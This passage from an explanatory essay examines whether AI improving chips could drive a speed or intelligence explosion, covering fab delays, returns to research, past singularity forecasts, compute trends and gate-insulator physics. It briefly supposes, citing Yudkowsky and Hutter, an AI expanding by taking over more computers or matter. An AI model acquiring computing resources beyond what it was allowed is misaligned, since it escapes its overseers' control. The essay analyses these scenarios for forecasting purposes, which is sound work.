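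A small delayed part can also set the speed of a physical chain reaction. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Only 0.6 percent of the neutrons appeared after a delay, but the reaction could not grow without them. If all the neutrons had appeared at once, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In Yudkowsky's scenario for an intelligence explosion, the AI improves itself by rewriting its software or taking over more computers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". That scenario avoids the slowest steps of the chip cycle, at least at first, and no longer relies on recursive Moore's law.

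### How long the steps take

An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand processing steps, and a wafer (the silicon disc that carries many chips) typically spends three to five months in the factory. Packaging and testing add several weeks. Engineers usually need at least one trial batch of a new design, and a mistake in the design can require another full pass through the factory.

Chip makers spend many years developing each new manufacturing process, and they can introduce one every two or three years only because they work on several at the same time. Factories also take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

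*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, estimates the delays in three kinds of feedback. When AI improves AI software, the main delay is the time it takes to train a new model, about three months. When AI improves chip technology, factories need months to adopt it and many more months to produce enough of the new chips. When AI and robots build more chip factories, the delay is years. Some chip improvements arrive sooner, because a factory can start making a new design within weeks if the design needs no new machines.

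AI researchers get faster only when most of them run on the new chips, so the speedup depends on how long it takes to make enough of them. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it would take about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year. By Epoch AI's count, the stock of chips grew faster in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months. A company could shorten the delay by giving its AI researchers the first new chips, though that would leave fewer for its other work.

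Suppose each doubling requires a four-month trial batch followed by eight months of production. These waits total a year, half of the original two-year cycle, so doublings could come at most once a year, however fast researchers worked. Chip technology would improve much faster than it does now, but not nearly as fast as in a takeoff lasting months.

These delays may not be permanent. Davidson and colleagues expect the quickest improvements to come first and to help AI shorten the slower steps, for example by finding faster ways to build factories. To show how fast physical production can be, they cite fruit flies, which grow from egg to adult in about seven days and can double their numbers in days. They concede that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software and that a general-purpose chip may take longer to make. The example shows that physics allows some computing machinery to reproduce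 quickly, but it gives little indication of how soon a chip factory could approach that speed.

The rate of progress also depends on whether the researchers need the results of one step before they can begin the next, as the table above assumes. A delay slows them much less if it only postpones the use of finished designs. Suppose that AI researchers can keep improving chips without waiting for results from the factory, and that each improvement reaches their own hardware exactly one year after they think of it. If they start at human speed and double chip speed with every two subjective years of work, they are about ten times as fast after five years, about a hundred times after six, and more than a million times by the end of the seventh. Their speed still never becomes infinite, but it grows much faster than exponentially.

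The effect of faster researchers on chip progress therefore depends largely on how much they can work out without experiments. More computing power allows better simulations, which could replace some tests. Running a thousand experiments at once also helps, since researchers can try many options in the time one experiment takes. But if each result determines which experiment to run next, the time per experiment limits progress however many laboratories there are. Jed's account of process development suggests that making transistors smaller would still require physical experiments, while designers could get much further by simulation.

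### How much harder each doubling has become

Even without any delays, the argument works only if each doubling takes no more work than the last. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

In their earlier working paper, Bloom and colleagues (2017) measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, then dividing it by the average wage of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They took the output of this research to be a steady doubling of transistors per chip every two years, or continuously compounded growth of about 35 percent a year. Since 18 times the effort produced the same rate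 of growth, each unit of effort had become one-eighteenth as productive, a decline of about 6.8 percent a year.

The estimated rise in research effort depends on whose research counts. Weighting each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents gives an 8-fold rise, while a broader measure gives 26-fold. Intel's spending, measured narrowly, rose 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the growth of one company. Missing early spending would exaggerate the rise, so the estimates include firms that have since disappeared to reduce that risk. The estimates also assume steady output, which probably understates the fall in research productivity. If Moore's law had slowed by 2014, productivity would have fallen further than estimated.

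Over 43 years, the number of transistors per chip doubled about 21 times, while annual research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. The transistor count therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so the rise in effort does not by itself defeat the doubling argument.

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use this kind of ratio to work out whether feedback makes progress accelerate. They define r, the returns to research, as the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Effort is counted in person-years, so 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 working for two. When effort grows exponentially, annual effort and total effort grow at the same rate, so r is the growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of effort.

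The figures from Bloom and colleagues give the same answer. Their model of research is

(dA/dt)/A = αA^(−β)S,

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. If A grows at a steady rate, S must grow β times as fast to make up for the rising difficulty. For chips, the researchers calculated β as 7/35, or 0.2. Since r is the inverse of β, it equals 5. Their narrowest industry-wide measure of effort gives an r of about 7, and their broadest about 4.6.

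Chips had the mildest diminishing returns of any field in the study that became harder to improve. For the American economy as a whole, β was 3.4, which corresponds to an r of only about 0.3. Research productivity in semiconductors fell quickly mainly because the industry increased its research so fast, which was worth doing as long as demand for better chips kept growing.

### When feedback outruns rising difficulty

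With an r of 5, each doubling takes 2^(1/5) = 1.15 times as much work as the one before. If each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, they do 1.15 times the work at twice the speed, so each doubling takes 57 percent as long as the one before. Starting with a two-year doubling, the whole series adds up to 4.7 years, compared with 4 years in Yudkowsky's original series, where each doubling takes 50 percent as long as the one before. When r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, which cancels the researchers' extra speed, and the doubling time stays constant.

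The same threshold appears when speed rises continuously. Let y be the total research effort so far, as a multiple of its starting value, so that y = 1 at the beginning. Chip speed is then y^r. If the researchers run on the chips, they also add new effort at that rate:

dy/dt = y^r.

This is the earlier equation dx/dt = x^p with r in place of p. For any r other than 1, its solution is

y = [1 − (r − 1)t]^(−1/(r − 1)).

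As before, y becomes infinite at t = 1/(r − 1) when r is greater than 1, and grows exponentially when r is exactly 1. When r is less than 1, y grows forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

The 1996 argument assumes more than an r above 1. It assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which makes speed an exponential function of effort and leads to the equation dy/dt = e^y. An exponential eventually outgrows y^r for every value of r. The historical record contradicts this assumption, but the conclusion that speed reaches infinity does not depend on it.

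Converting t into years requires an estimate of how much research has already gone into chips. If effort has been growing by 6.7 percent a year, as an 18-fold rise over 43 years implies, all past research adds up to about 15 years of work at the latest rate. Suppose that AI researchers begin with the capacity of the present workforce and never have to wait for anything:

| Returns to research (r) | Years until chips are twice as fast | Years until the formula reaches infinity |
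|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 8.1 | 74 |
| 1 | 10.3 | never |

With the same two-year doubling time but no diminishing returns, computing speed reached infinity after 2.9 years. Diminishing returns as mild as those of the past half-century would therefore delay that point by less than a year. They make a large difference only if r falls far. If r is only slightly above 1, growth stays slow for many decades before anything dramatic happens.

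The r of 5 is for transistors per chip, but Yudkowsky's version of the argument depends on researchers thinking faster. Since 2004, clock speed has grown only about 2.5 percent a year. Dividing that by the growth in research effort gives an r of about 0.4, far below the threshold. This comparison is crude, because chip makers directed most of their research at other goals after clock speeds stalled. Still, the r of 5 fits Solomonoff's version, which requires only cheaper computing, better than Yudkowsky's.

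Adding researchers helps less than speeding up research by the same factor, because researchers accidentally duplicate one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates that 100 times as much research effort in a single year is worth only as much as doing research 30 times faster. It also calculates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to jump about 21-fold because of duplication alone. If ideas keep getting harder to find, effort would then have to grow by about 40 percent a year to keep up that pace, ending at roughly 620 times its original level.

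Human institutions could not reach these multiples, but the number of AI researchers can grow much faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the 18-fold increase in chip researchers since the 1970s with what a company could do once it had an artificial researcher. The company could probably run 20 times as many copies within weeks, or within hours if it gave them priority over other computing work. On the figures above, 20 times the present effort would match all past chip research in about nine months. At an r of 5, that should double chip performance five times. Allowing for duplicated work, the five doublings would take about a year and a half.

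Five doublings in nine months would take less than two months each, which is less time than a single wafer spends in the factory. With enough researchers, physical delays would limit progress long before a shortage of ideas did. These delays also make it doubtful that r describes the whole process, since r was measured while researchers, laboratories and factories all grew together.

### From 5 to 4, and a 65 percent chance

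Davidson and colleagues adjusted r before applying it to the future. They started with an r of about 5 for computing power per dollar, counting all the inputs to hardware research. They lowered it to 3 because AI would at first supply only the thinking, which they assumed makes up 60 percent of those inputs. They then doubled it to 6 because better chips would let developers train more capable AI models as well as run more copies of existing ones. Finally, they reduced it to perhaps 4 because the easiest improvements come first, so r should fall over time.

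They allowed for a further, unquantified reduction in r because many experts believe that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but they still considered r "comfortably above 1". Setting aside regulation and other human obstacles, they gave a probability of very roughly 65 percent that AI improving chip technology would by itself make progress accelerate. They expect any acceleration to end eventually, when r drops below 1 near some physical limit.

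The reduction of r from 5 to 3 is the step most vulnerable to the problem of waiting. Multiplying r by 60 percent treats thinking and physical work as partial substitutes, so that researchers with a fixed set of laboratories could make unlimited progress by thinking hard enough. That is reasonable for a modest increase in thinking. But when AI researchers are a thousand times as fast as their equipment, more thinking may add almost nothing until the next result comes in, and the effective r could be close to zero. The example with fixed delays assumes the opposite, that no amount of thought can replace a physical step. Real chip research is probably somewhere in between, and nobody has measured where.

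The allowance for physical limits is also hard to estimate because other factors slow progress too. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, notes that physical limits and rising research costs act on Moore's law at the same time and that their effects are hard to separate. Some of the 18-fold rise in effort may already be due to an approaching physical limit. If so, r was higher than 5 in the early decades and is lower than 5 now, and the 43-year average overstates r for the next doublings.

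A probability of 65 percent seems defensible for the modest claim that chip progress would speed up for a while, but it gives much less support to a speed explosion. Acceleration requires only that each doubling takes less time than the last. In the example with a one-year wait, this is true of every doubling, yet the doubling time never falls below a year.

### What AI has done in chip design so far

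AI already helps design the chips it runs on. In 2021, Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described a system, later named AlphaChip, that places the large blocks of a chip. It learns by trial and error, and trains on earlier chips before it starts on a new one. It produced layouts in under six hours, whereas human engineers needed months, and the researchers judged its layouts to be as good or better in power consumption, speed and area. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its AI chips. The company reported in 2024 that AlphaChip's layouts for one of them, Trillium, had wires 6.2 percent shorter than those in its human designers' layouts.

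Other specialists disputed the result. In 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques and commercial software usually did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped the training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. The journal *Nature* investigated the complaints and kept the paper, with an addendum in 2024. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the system is useful, but weak evidence of how much it improves on the best alternatives.

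AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, writes many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the best. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip, and engineers adopted the simpler version after checking it. Google DeepMind acknowledged that standard design software had found the same saving at a later stage of the design process. AlphaEvolve contributed more through software, making one of the main calculations in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. AI did speed up the development of AI in this case, but doubling the speed of training would take about 70 successive gains of 1 percent.

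Mirhoseini and Goldie have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate all of chip design and raised $300 million in January 2026. If it succeeds, designs that now take years could be ready in weeks, but a factory would still need months to turn each one into a chip.

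## Whether computing speed predicts what AI can do

The doubling argument concerns how fast AI systems would improve once they are as able as human researchers. Forecasters have also used the hardware trend to predict when AI will reach that point. That prediction requires an estimate of how much computing a human-level mind needs, and it assumes that somebody will have the software by the time the hardware is affordable. The doubling argument needs neither, because it starts from human-level AI, but it does require that more computing make AI systems more productive as researchers.

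Many texts go from predicting when AI will reach or exceed human intelligence to predicting how fast it will improve afterwards. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and said he based this largely on the steady progress of hardware. He then wrote that progress would become far more rapid, perhaps "in the blink of an eye". The hardware trend does not support this second claim, which Vinge based on an analogy with evolution. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try out ideas in their heads, and he thought machines that ran such simulations much faster would bring a similar jump. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes both predictions in one sentence of *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, where he says AI will "reach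 and immediately soar past human-level intelligence" by 2029.

### Forecasts that put a date on human-level AI

In 1985, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars and that its price would keep halving every four years, making it about a thousand times cheaper after forty years. He thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were advancing computer science, so ten thousand machines should match them. Those machines would have cost $100 billion in 1985 but $100 million in 2025. His equations start with those machines in 2025 and reach infinity about 11 years later in his middle case, or around 2036. He thought the date also depended on finding a general theory of problem solving, which he considered the most critical bottleneck, and he allowed anything from 1 to 50 years for someone to find it.

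*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina's. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. In 1990, $1,000 bought a million instructions per second. Reaching 10^14 for the same price takes almost 27 doublings, which at 18 months each would end in 2030. Moravec thought the pace was quickening and expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

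Moravec checked the estimate of the brain's computing speed against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because Moravec had no independent reason to choose a thirtieth.

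Vinge gave a range of dates instead of a calculation. He reported on a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's earlier estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute much more than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

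Yudkowsky's 1996 essay told readers to combine current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, "and the numbers match in: 2021" (quoted in Papworth, 2005, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*). Chalmers lists this as a prediction of a singularity by 2021. On a literal reading, though, the hardware matches a brain in 2021 and the four-year series reaches infinity in 2025.

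Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has the most elaborate calculation. He assumed that a brain performs 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the rest of the calculation, starting with $1,000 buying about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's purchases add 10^26 calculations per second, equal to ten billion brains. Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 rather than the early 2030s because he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by then, which would make each year's new computing a billion times as powerful as all human brains together. This would require computing per dollar to double about every five months from the early 2030s.

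### How the forecasts turned out

In 2025, Nvidia's B200 chip cost about $40,000 and performed 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) calculates a price of $18 per trillion operations per second from these figures, and finds that this price has been falling by about 30 percent a year, halving every two years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) supports that rate, finding that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years while their prices doubled every five, so the price of a given computing speed also halved every two years.

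The brain's computing speed is much harder to measure than a chip's. In a report for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance at tasks, but he warns that the science is far from settled. That range spans a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If speed doubles every two years, this uncertainty alone moves the date when chips reach the required speed by about 27 years. The machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers gave a higher estimate in 2015, arguing that a brain needs at least 10^21 FLOP per second, and concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* (2021) disputes that figure.

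Three of the forecasts named a price that one can now check:

| Forecast | Hardware expected | What it cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | One brain's worth for about $10,000 in 2025 | $18,000 if a brain needs 10^15 FLOP per second; from $180 to $1.8 million across Carlsmith's range |
| Moravec | 10^14 instructions per second for $1,000 in the 2020s | $1,800 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 by about 2020 | $180,000 |

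Solomonoff came close by luck, because two errors almost cancelled. Ten million dollars in 1985 bought at most about a billion operations per second, so his figure for the brain was about a million times lower than the middle of Carlsmith's range. He also assumed that computing per dollar would improve a thousandfold, but it has since improved more than 500 million times, partly through the use of lower-precision numbers.

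Moravec was nearly right about the price of 10^14 operations per second, and at 30 percent a year it should drop below $1,000 in about 2027. But his figure was for general-purpose instructions, and the chips that reach this speed at this price are specialised for AI arithmetic. An ordinary $1,000 processor is still far slower. He also expected memory to keep up with speed, and put the brain's memory at 100 trillion bytes. That much hard disc storage cost about $2,000 in 2025, but the fast memory that an AI chip works from has doubled only about every 3.3 years. Holding that much in fast memory would take more than 500 B200s.

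Kurzweil expected computing to get cheaper faster than it has. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, he expected $1,000 to buy around 10^16 operations per second in 2023, but even his own data were two orders of magnitude lower. David Honigmann's review of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel gives a figure of 48 billion computations per second for a dollar, which implies a similar shortfall. Kurzweil has since quoted half a trillion per dollar, which would reduce the shortfall to a factor of 20. The error grows with time. If the price of computing keeps falling by 30 percent a year, $1,000 will buy about 7 × 10^16 operations per second in 2045, more than a billion times less than his calculation requires. His figure for 2045 is also about 30 million times higher than the maximum efficiency assumed in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation.

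Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that he had used his chart of computing per dollar for most of his predictions. Yet his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up much better than the chart. As of late 2026, AI systems rival or beat specialists at much of mathematics, programming and scientific calculation, though none has the full range of human abilities. The date could turn out about right even though the hardware estimate behind it was wrong by a factor of a hundred, which suggests that the forecast depended little on that estimate.

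Hardware progressed faster than Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast, but AI progressed more slowly. The fastest supercomputer that year performed more than 4 × 10^17 operations per second, above the top of Carlsmith's range, but it ran nothing like human-level AI. An earlier forecast by Moravec had the same problem. In 1988 he put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and expected human-level machines around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed by 2002, but no human-level machine followed. Vinge's range runs until 2030, so it may still be right. He was right that software would probably lag, and that human-level machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

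The link between hardware and ability was the weakest part of the forecasts. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP per second, supercomputers matched it in 2008, and 18 years later AI still lacked some human abilities. One reason is that the forecasters mostly counted the computing needed to run a mind and left out the computing needed to train one. Training a leading model takes more than 10^25 operations, which would take a machine running at 10^15 FLOP per second over 300 years. Moravec partly foresaw this. He suggested that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would do the learning and that manufacturers would copy the results into every robot. But he still based his date on the price of the robot's computer.

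### Software as the bottleneck

In 2010, Chalmers concluded from the history of AI that "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, not hardware". He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the probability of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat above one half.

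By then Yudkowsky had reached a similar view. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he called Moore's law "a red herring" and said he did not think anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive. Chalmers notes that the 1996 essay's web page is labeled "obsolete". On his own site, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" and says the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law. His change of mind does not refute the essay's argument, but people who cite the essay as his forecast are citing a view he gave up long ago.

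Moravec and Hanson discussed this question in 1998, in an exchange published with Moravec's paper. Moravec claimed that AI had stood still for thirty years because its programs kept running on machines that did about a million instructions per second. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but money was short and the number of research groups grew, so AI researchers did not get faster machines. Hanson asked whether progress would then speed up if funders gave supercomputers to a few researchers and fired the rest. He also pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because those fields needed so much computing. Most had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster machines might not help with those.

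Moravec replied that giving the equipment of 99 percent of AI laboratories to the remaining 1 percent would make each of their computers 100 times as powerful. That was equal to about seven years of progress at the pace of the time, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 percent. He also thought the field had made a giant mistake by copying only conscious reasoning, because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge.

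The game of Go shows how both could be right. *The Curve of Capability* (2010) recounts that the strongest Go programs of the 1990s and early 2000s relied on handwritten rules, and some gained nothing from a faster processor. In the late 2000s, programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. After that, each doubling of computing power raised a program's rating by a roughly constant amount. Software was the bottleneck until programmers had a method that could use more hardware.

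### What more computing bought

Something similar happened in AI as a whole. In 2012, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers used a training method from the 1980s, and were able to train a large enough network by running it on two graphics processors. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) found that the computing used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from about 2010 to 2022, and about every ten months for the largest models. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly with the computing used to train it, by about 11 percent for every tenfold increase.

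This is good evidence for Moravec's view that AI had been short of computing power, and against the view that faster machines hardly matter. It is weaker evidence for forecasts based on Moore's law, because most of the extra computing came from spending more money and training for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that better software halved the computing needed to reach a given performance every 8.4 months (with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months), or a gain of 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI's figures for the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs imply that the computing used in training grew about 3.6 times a year. Multiplying the two gains shows that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better software) grew almost tenfold a year. Faster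 chips accounted for only about 15 percent of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Price data lead to a similar conclusion. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how fast the cost of reaching a given test score falls each year, then divides out the effect of cheaper hardware. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, hardware cut the cost of a fixed score by a factor of about 1.3 each year and better algorithms cut it by a factor of about 3, at least for models that anyone can download. Hardware therefore accounts for about a fifth of the improvement. The algorithmic figure is uncertain. On one test of graduate-level science questions, it was 3.22, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

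These shares probably understate the importance of chips, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and a method that works only at large scale is useless to someone with a small computer. But a forecast based on chips alone leaves out most of what has changed. Chalmers was right that AI needed new algorithms, but he seems to have overestimated how long it would take to find ones that worked, perhaps because few people in 2010 expected fairly simple methods to achieve so much with enough computing.

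### Whether ability grows as fast as computing

Exponential growth in computing power need not bring exponential growth in ability, even if more computing always brings more ability. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this objection in a 2018 post for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, using chess as his example. Over more than thirty years, the computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially and their algorithms improved at a similar rate, but the programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line.

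Felten considered the possibility that designing better machines is like chess, so that an exponential improvement in a machine's intelligence produces only a linear improvement in its designs. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a time T it reaches roughly T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth, so there is no intelligence explosion. As someone who had studied computational complexity theory, he found such diminishing returns "very plausible" for machine design, though he did not think anyone could be sure.

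However, the straight line depends on the scale. Chess uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64 percent, or odds of 1.8 to 1. A 200-point lead gives odds of 3.2 to 1, and a 400-point lead gives 10 to 1. The odds for a lead of d points are 10^(d/400). Each added point multiplies the odds by the same factor, so when a player's rating rises in a straight line, their odds against an opponent with a fixed rating grow exponentially.

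Moravec's chess figures show that the same progress can look linear in rating points and enormous in odds of winning. The best programs went from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. That is about 80 points per doubling, although some of the gain came from better programming. By the Elo formula, a lead of 1,900 points gives odds of about 56,000 to 1.

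Hutter shows that changing the scale used to measure intelligence can even make it infinite. If perfect chess play counts as an intelligence of 1, and the best program at time t has an intelligence of t, the program approaches perfection steadily as t approaches 1. If intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − t) instead, the same program becomes infinitely intelligent at t = 1, even though its moves are the same. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but admits that in a richer world, a tiny advantage on that kind of scale could decide who survives.

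Ratings and odds cannot answer Felten's question because they do not measure how much a better machine contributes to designing the next one. Returns to research come closer to measuring this. For chips, they have been about 5, whereas Felten's model implies returns close to zero. But the figure for chips reflects employing more researchers, not more intelligent ones, so it does not show how much an increase in intelligence would add.

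Felten's objection about diminishing returns also applies much more to an intelligence explosion than to a speed explosion. Doubling a chess program's computing power lets it search further but improves its play only slightly. But an AI researcher that runs twice as fast does twice as much thinking per calendar year, no matter how hard it is to increase its intelligence.

### What an observer and a participant would notice

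Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. He called a fast but otherwise human mind "weakly superhuman", and thought that most speculation about superintelligence concerned only this kind. Hutter worked out what different observers would notice if computing power exploded but intelligence did not.

He first considered what human observers outside the computers would see. In what he called an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient at computing, and the society of minds running on it speeds up. At first the observers can record events and study them in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Eventually their recording equipment cannot keep up, and they can measure only coarse physical properties such as heat. Even a complete recording might look like noise, because well-compressed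 information is indistinguishable from random data. The fast minds could slow down to talk to people, but they could convey information only as fast as a human brain can absorb it. In an outward explosion, the computers take over more and more matter without becoming more efficient. The observers would notice that at once, since they would be competing with the computers for resources.

In both cases, the observers would see thinking speed up, and perhaps become more intelligent for a while, until they could no longer follow it. They would not witness unlimited intelligence. Hutter added that if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already near it, people could replay the recordings slowly and understand them, as long as their equipment kept up.

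The participants might notice even less, since they could tell that their whole world had sped up only because events outside would seem to slow down. If speed becomes infinite at a definite date, the participants experience an endless future within a finite time outside. Hutter compares this to a black hole in reverse. An astronaut who falls into an ordinary black hole reaches the centre in a finite time by his own watch, while a distant observer never sees him finish crossing the edge. If the extra computing power instead goes into creating more minds, no individual speeds up. The society may invent things faster, but Hutter saw no clear evidence that larger groups make more intelligent decisions.

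If a mind speeds up but its surroundings do not, it has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it receives less new information per hour of thought. Hutter suspected that anyone can do only so much with limited information. The AI researchers in the doubling argument would be in this position whenever they needed results from a factory. If they thought a thousand times faster than humans, a four-month production run would last more than 330 years for them.

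## The insulation limit

The doubling argument assumes that physical limits are far away. When someone in Silicon Valley asked Stephen Hawking what would limit Moore's law, he answered "the speed of light and the atomic nature of matter". Moore recounts this in Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) and says Hawking was more or less right. The atomic limit came first. By 2003 the gate insulator, the layer that separates a transistor's control electrode from its channel, was about five atoms thick, and electrons were passing through it.

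### Why the insulator had to get thinner

The gate and the channel face each other across the insulator like the two plates of a capacitor. A voltage on the gate pulls electrons into the channel, and the number of electrons depends on the capacitance. For each unit of area, this is

C = ε₀k/t,

where t is the insulator's thickness, ε₀ is a physical constant and k is the dielectric constant, which measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field. Silicon dioxide, the standard insulator from the 1960s until 2007, has a k of 3.9. Saraswat explains in *MOS Gate Dielectrics*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, that the current through a transistor is proportional to the charge in the channel multiplied by its speed. Halving the thickness therefore roughly doubles the current at a given voltage, or lets a lower voltage do the same job.

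Short channels also need thin insulators because of the drain, the terminal where electrons leave. The drain's voltage creates an electric field that reaches some way into the channel. This hardly matters in a long channel, but in a short one the field can pull electrons across even when the gate is off, so the gate has to be close enough to counteract it. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, derived a rule of thumb that the insulator should be no thicker than a twentieth to a twenty-fifth of the channel's length. By this rule, a channel of 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) can have an insulator 4 to 5 nanometres thick, while a channel of 25 nanometres needs one no thicker than 1 to 1.25 nanometres. A single silicon atom is about 0.26 nanometres across.

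### Why thin insulators leak

An electron normally lacks the energy to enter the insulator, just as a slow ball cannot roll over a hill. But electrons also behave as waves, and the wave fades gradually inside the barrier instead of stopping at its edge. If the barrier is thin enough, part of the wave reaches the far side, and the electron has some chance of appearing there. Physicists call this tunnelling. Its probability is roughly

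e^(−2κt), with κ = √(2mφ)/ħ,

where φ is the height of the energy barrier, m is the effective mass of an electron inside the insulator and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. In *The relentless march of the MOSFET gate oxide thickness to zero*, Timp, Bude and colleagues (2000) matched their measurements on layers of 1.3 to 3.1 nanometres with a barrier of 3.15 electronvolts and half the mass of a free electron. These values make κ about 6.4 per nanometre, so leakage rises tenfold each time the layer loses 0.18 nanometres. Removing one atom's width multiplies the leakage by about 28. Going from 3 nanometres to 1.2 multiplies it by about ten billion.

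The simple formula leaves out the voltage across the layer and the roughness of its surfaces. In practice, estimates of the thinning needed to raise leakage tenfold range from about 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres.

Leakage on this scale wastes a lot of power because a chip has many gates. The trade magazine Compound Semiconductor assumed a total gate area of 0.1 square centimetres and calculated that a 1.2-nanometre layer would waste 10 watts at a supply of 1 volt, even with the chip idle. By the formula above, thinning the layer by one more atom's width would raise this to about 280 watts. The best processors of 2002 used 50 to 100 watts in total. Lowering the voltage would help little, since Taur found that the current through such thin layers hardly depends on voltage.

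### The four-atom minimum

In June 1999, David Muller and colleagues at Bell Labs reported in *Nature* how thin silicon dioxide could be and still insulate. Based on trends at the time, the industry expected that by 2012 it would need a layer less than a nanometre thick, or about five silicon atoms across. At least two of those five atoms would be at the layer's surfaces, touching the silicon on either side, and researchers disagreed about what happened there.

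The team cut slices of the gates thin enough for an electron beam to pass through. The beam was 0.2 to 0.5 nanometres wide, so the team could examine the insulator point by point. Some electrons in the beam lose energy by knocking an inner electron of an oxygen atom into an empty energy level. The amount of energy they lose shows which empty levels exist around that atom. In a good insulator, the lowest empty level is so high that electrons from outside cannot reach it.

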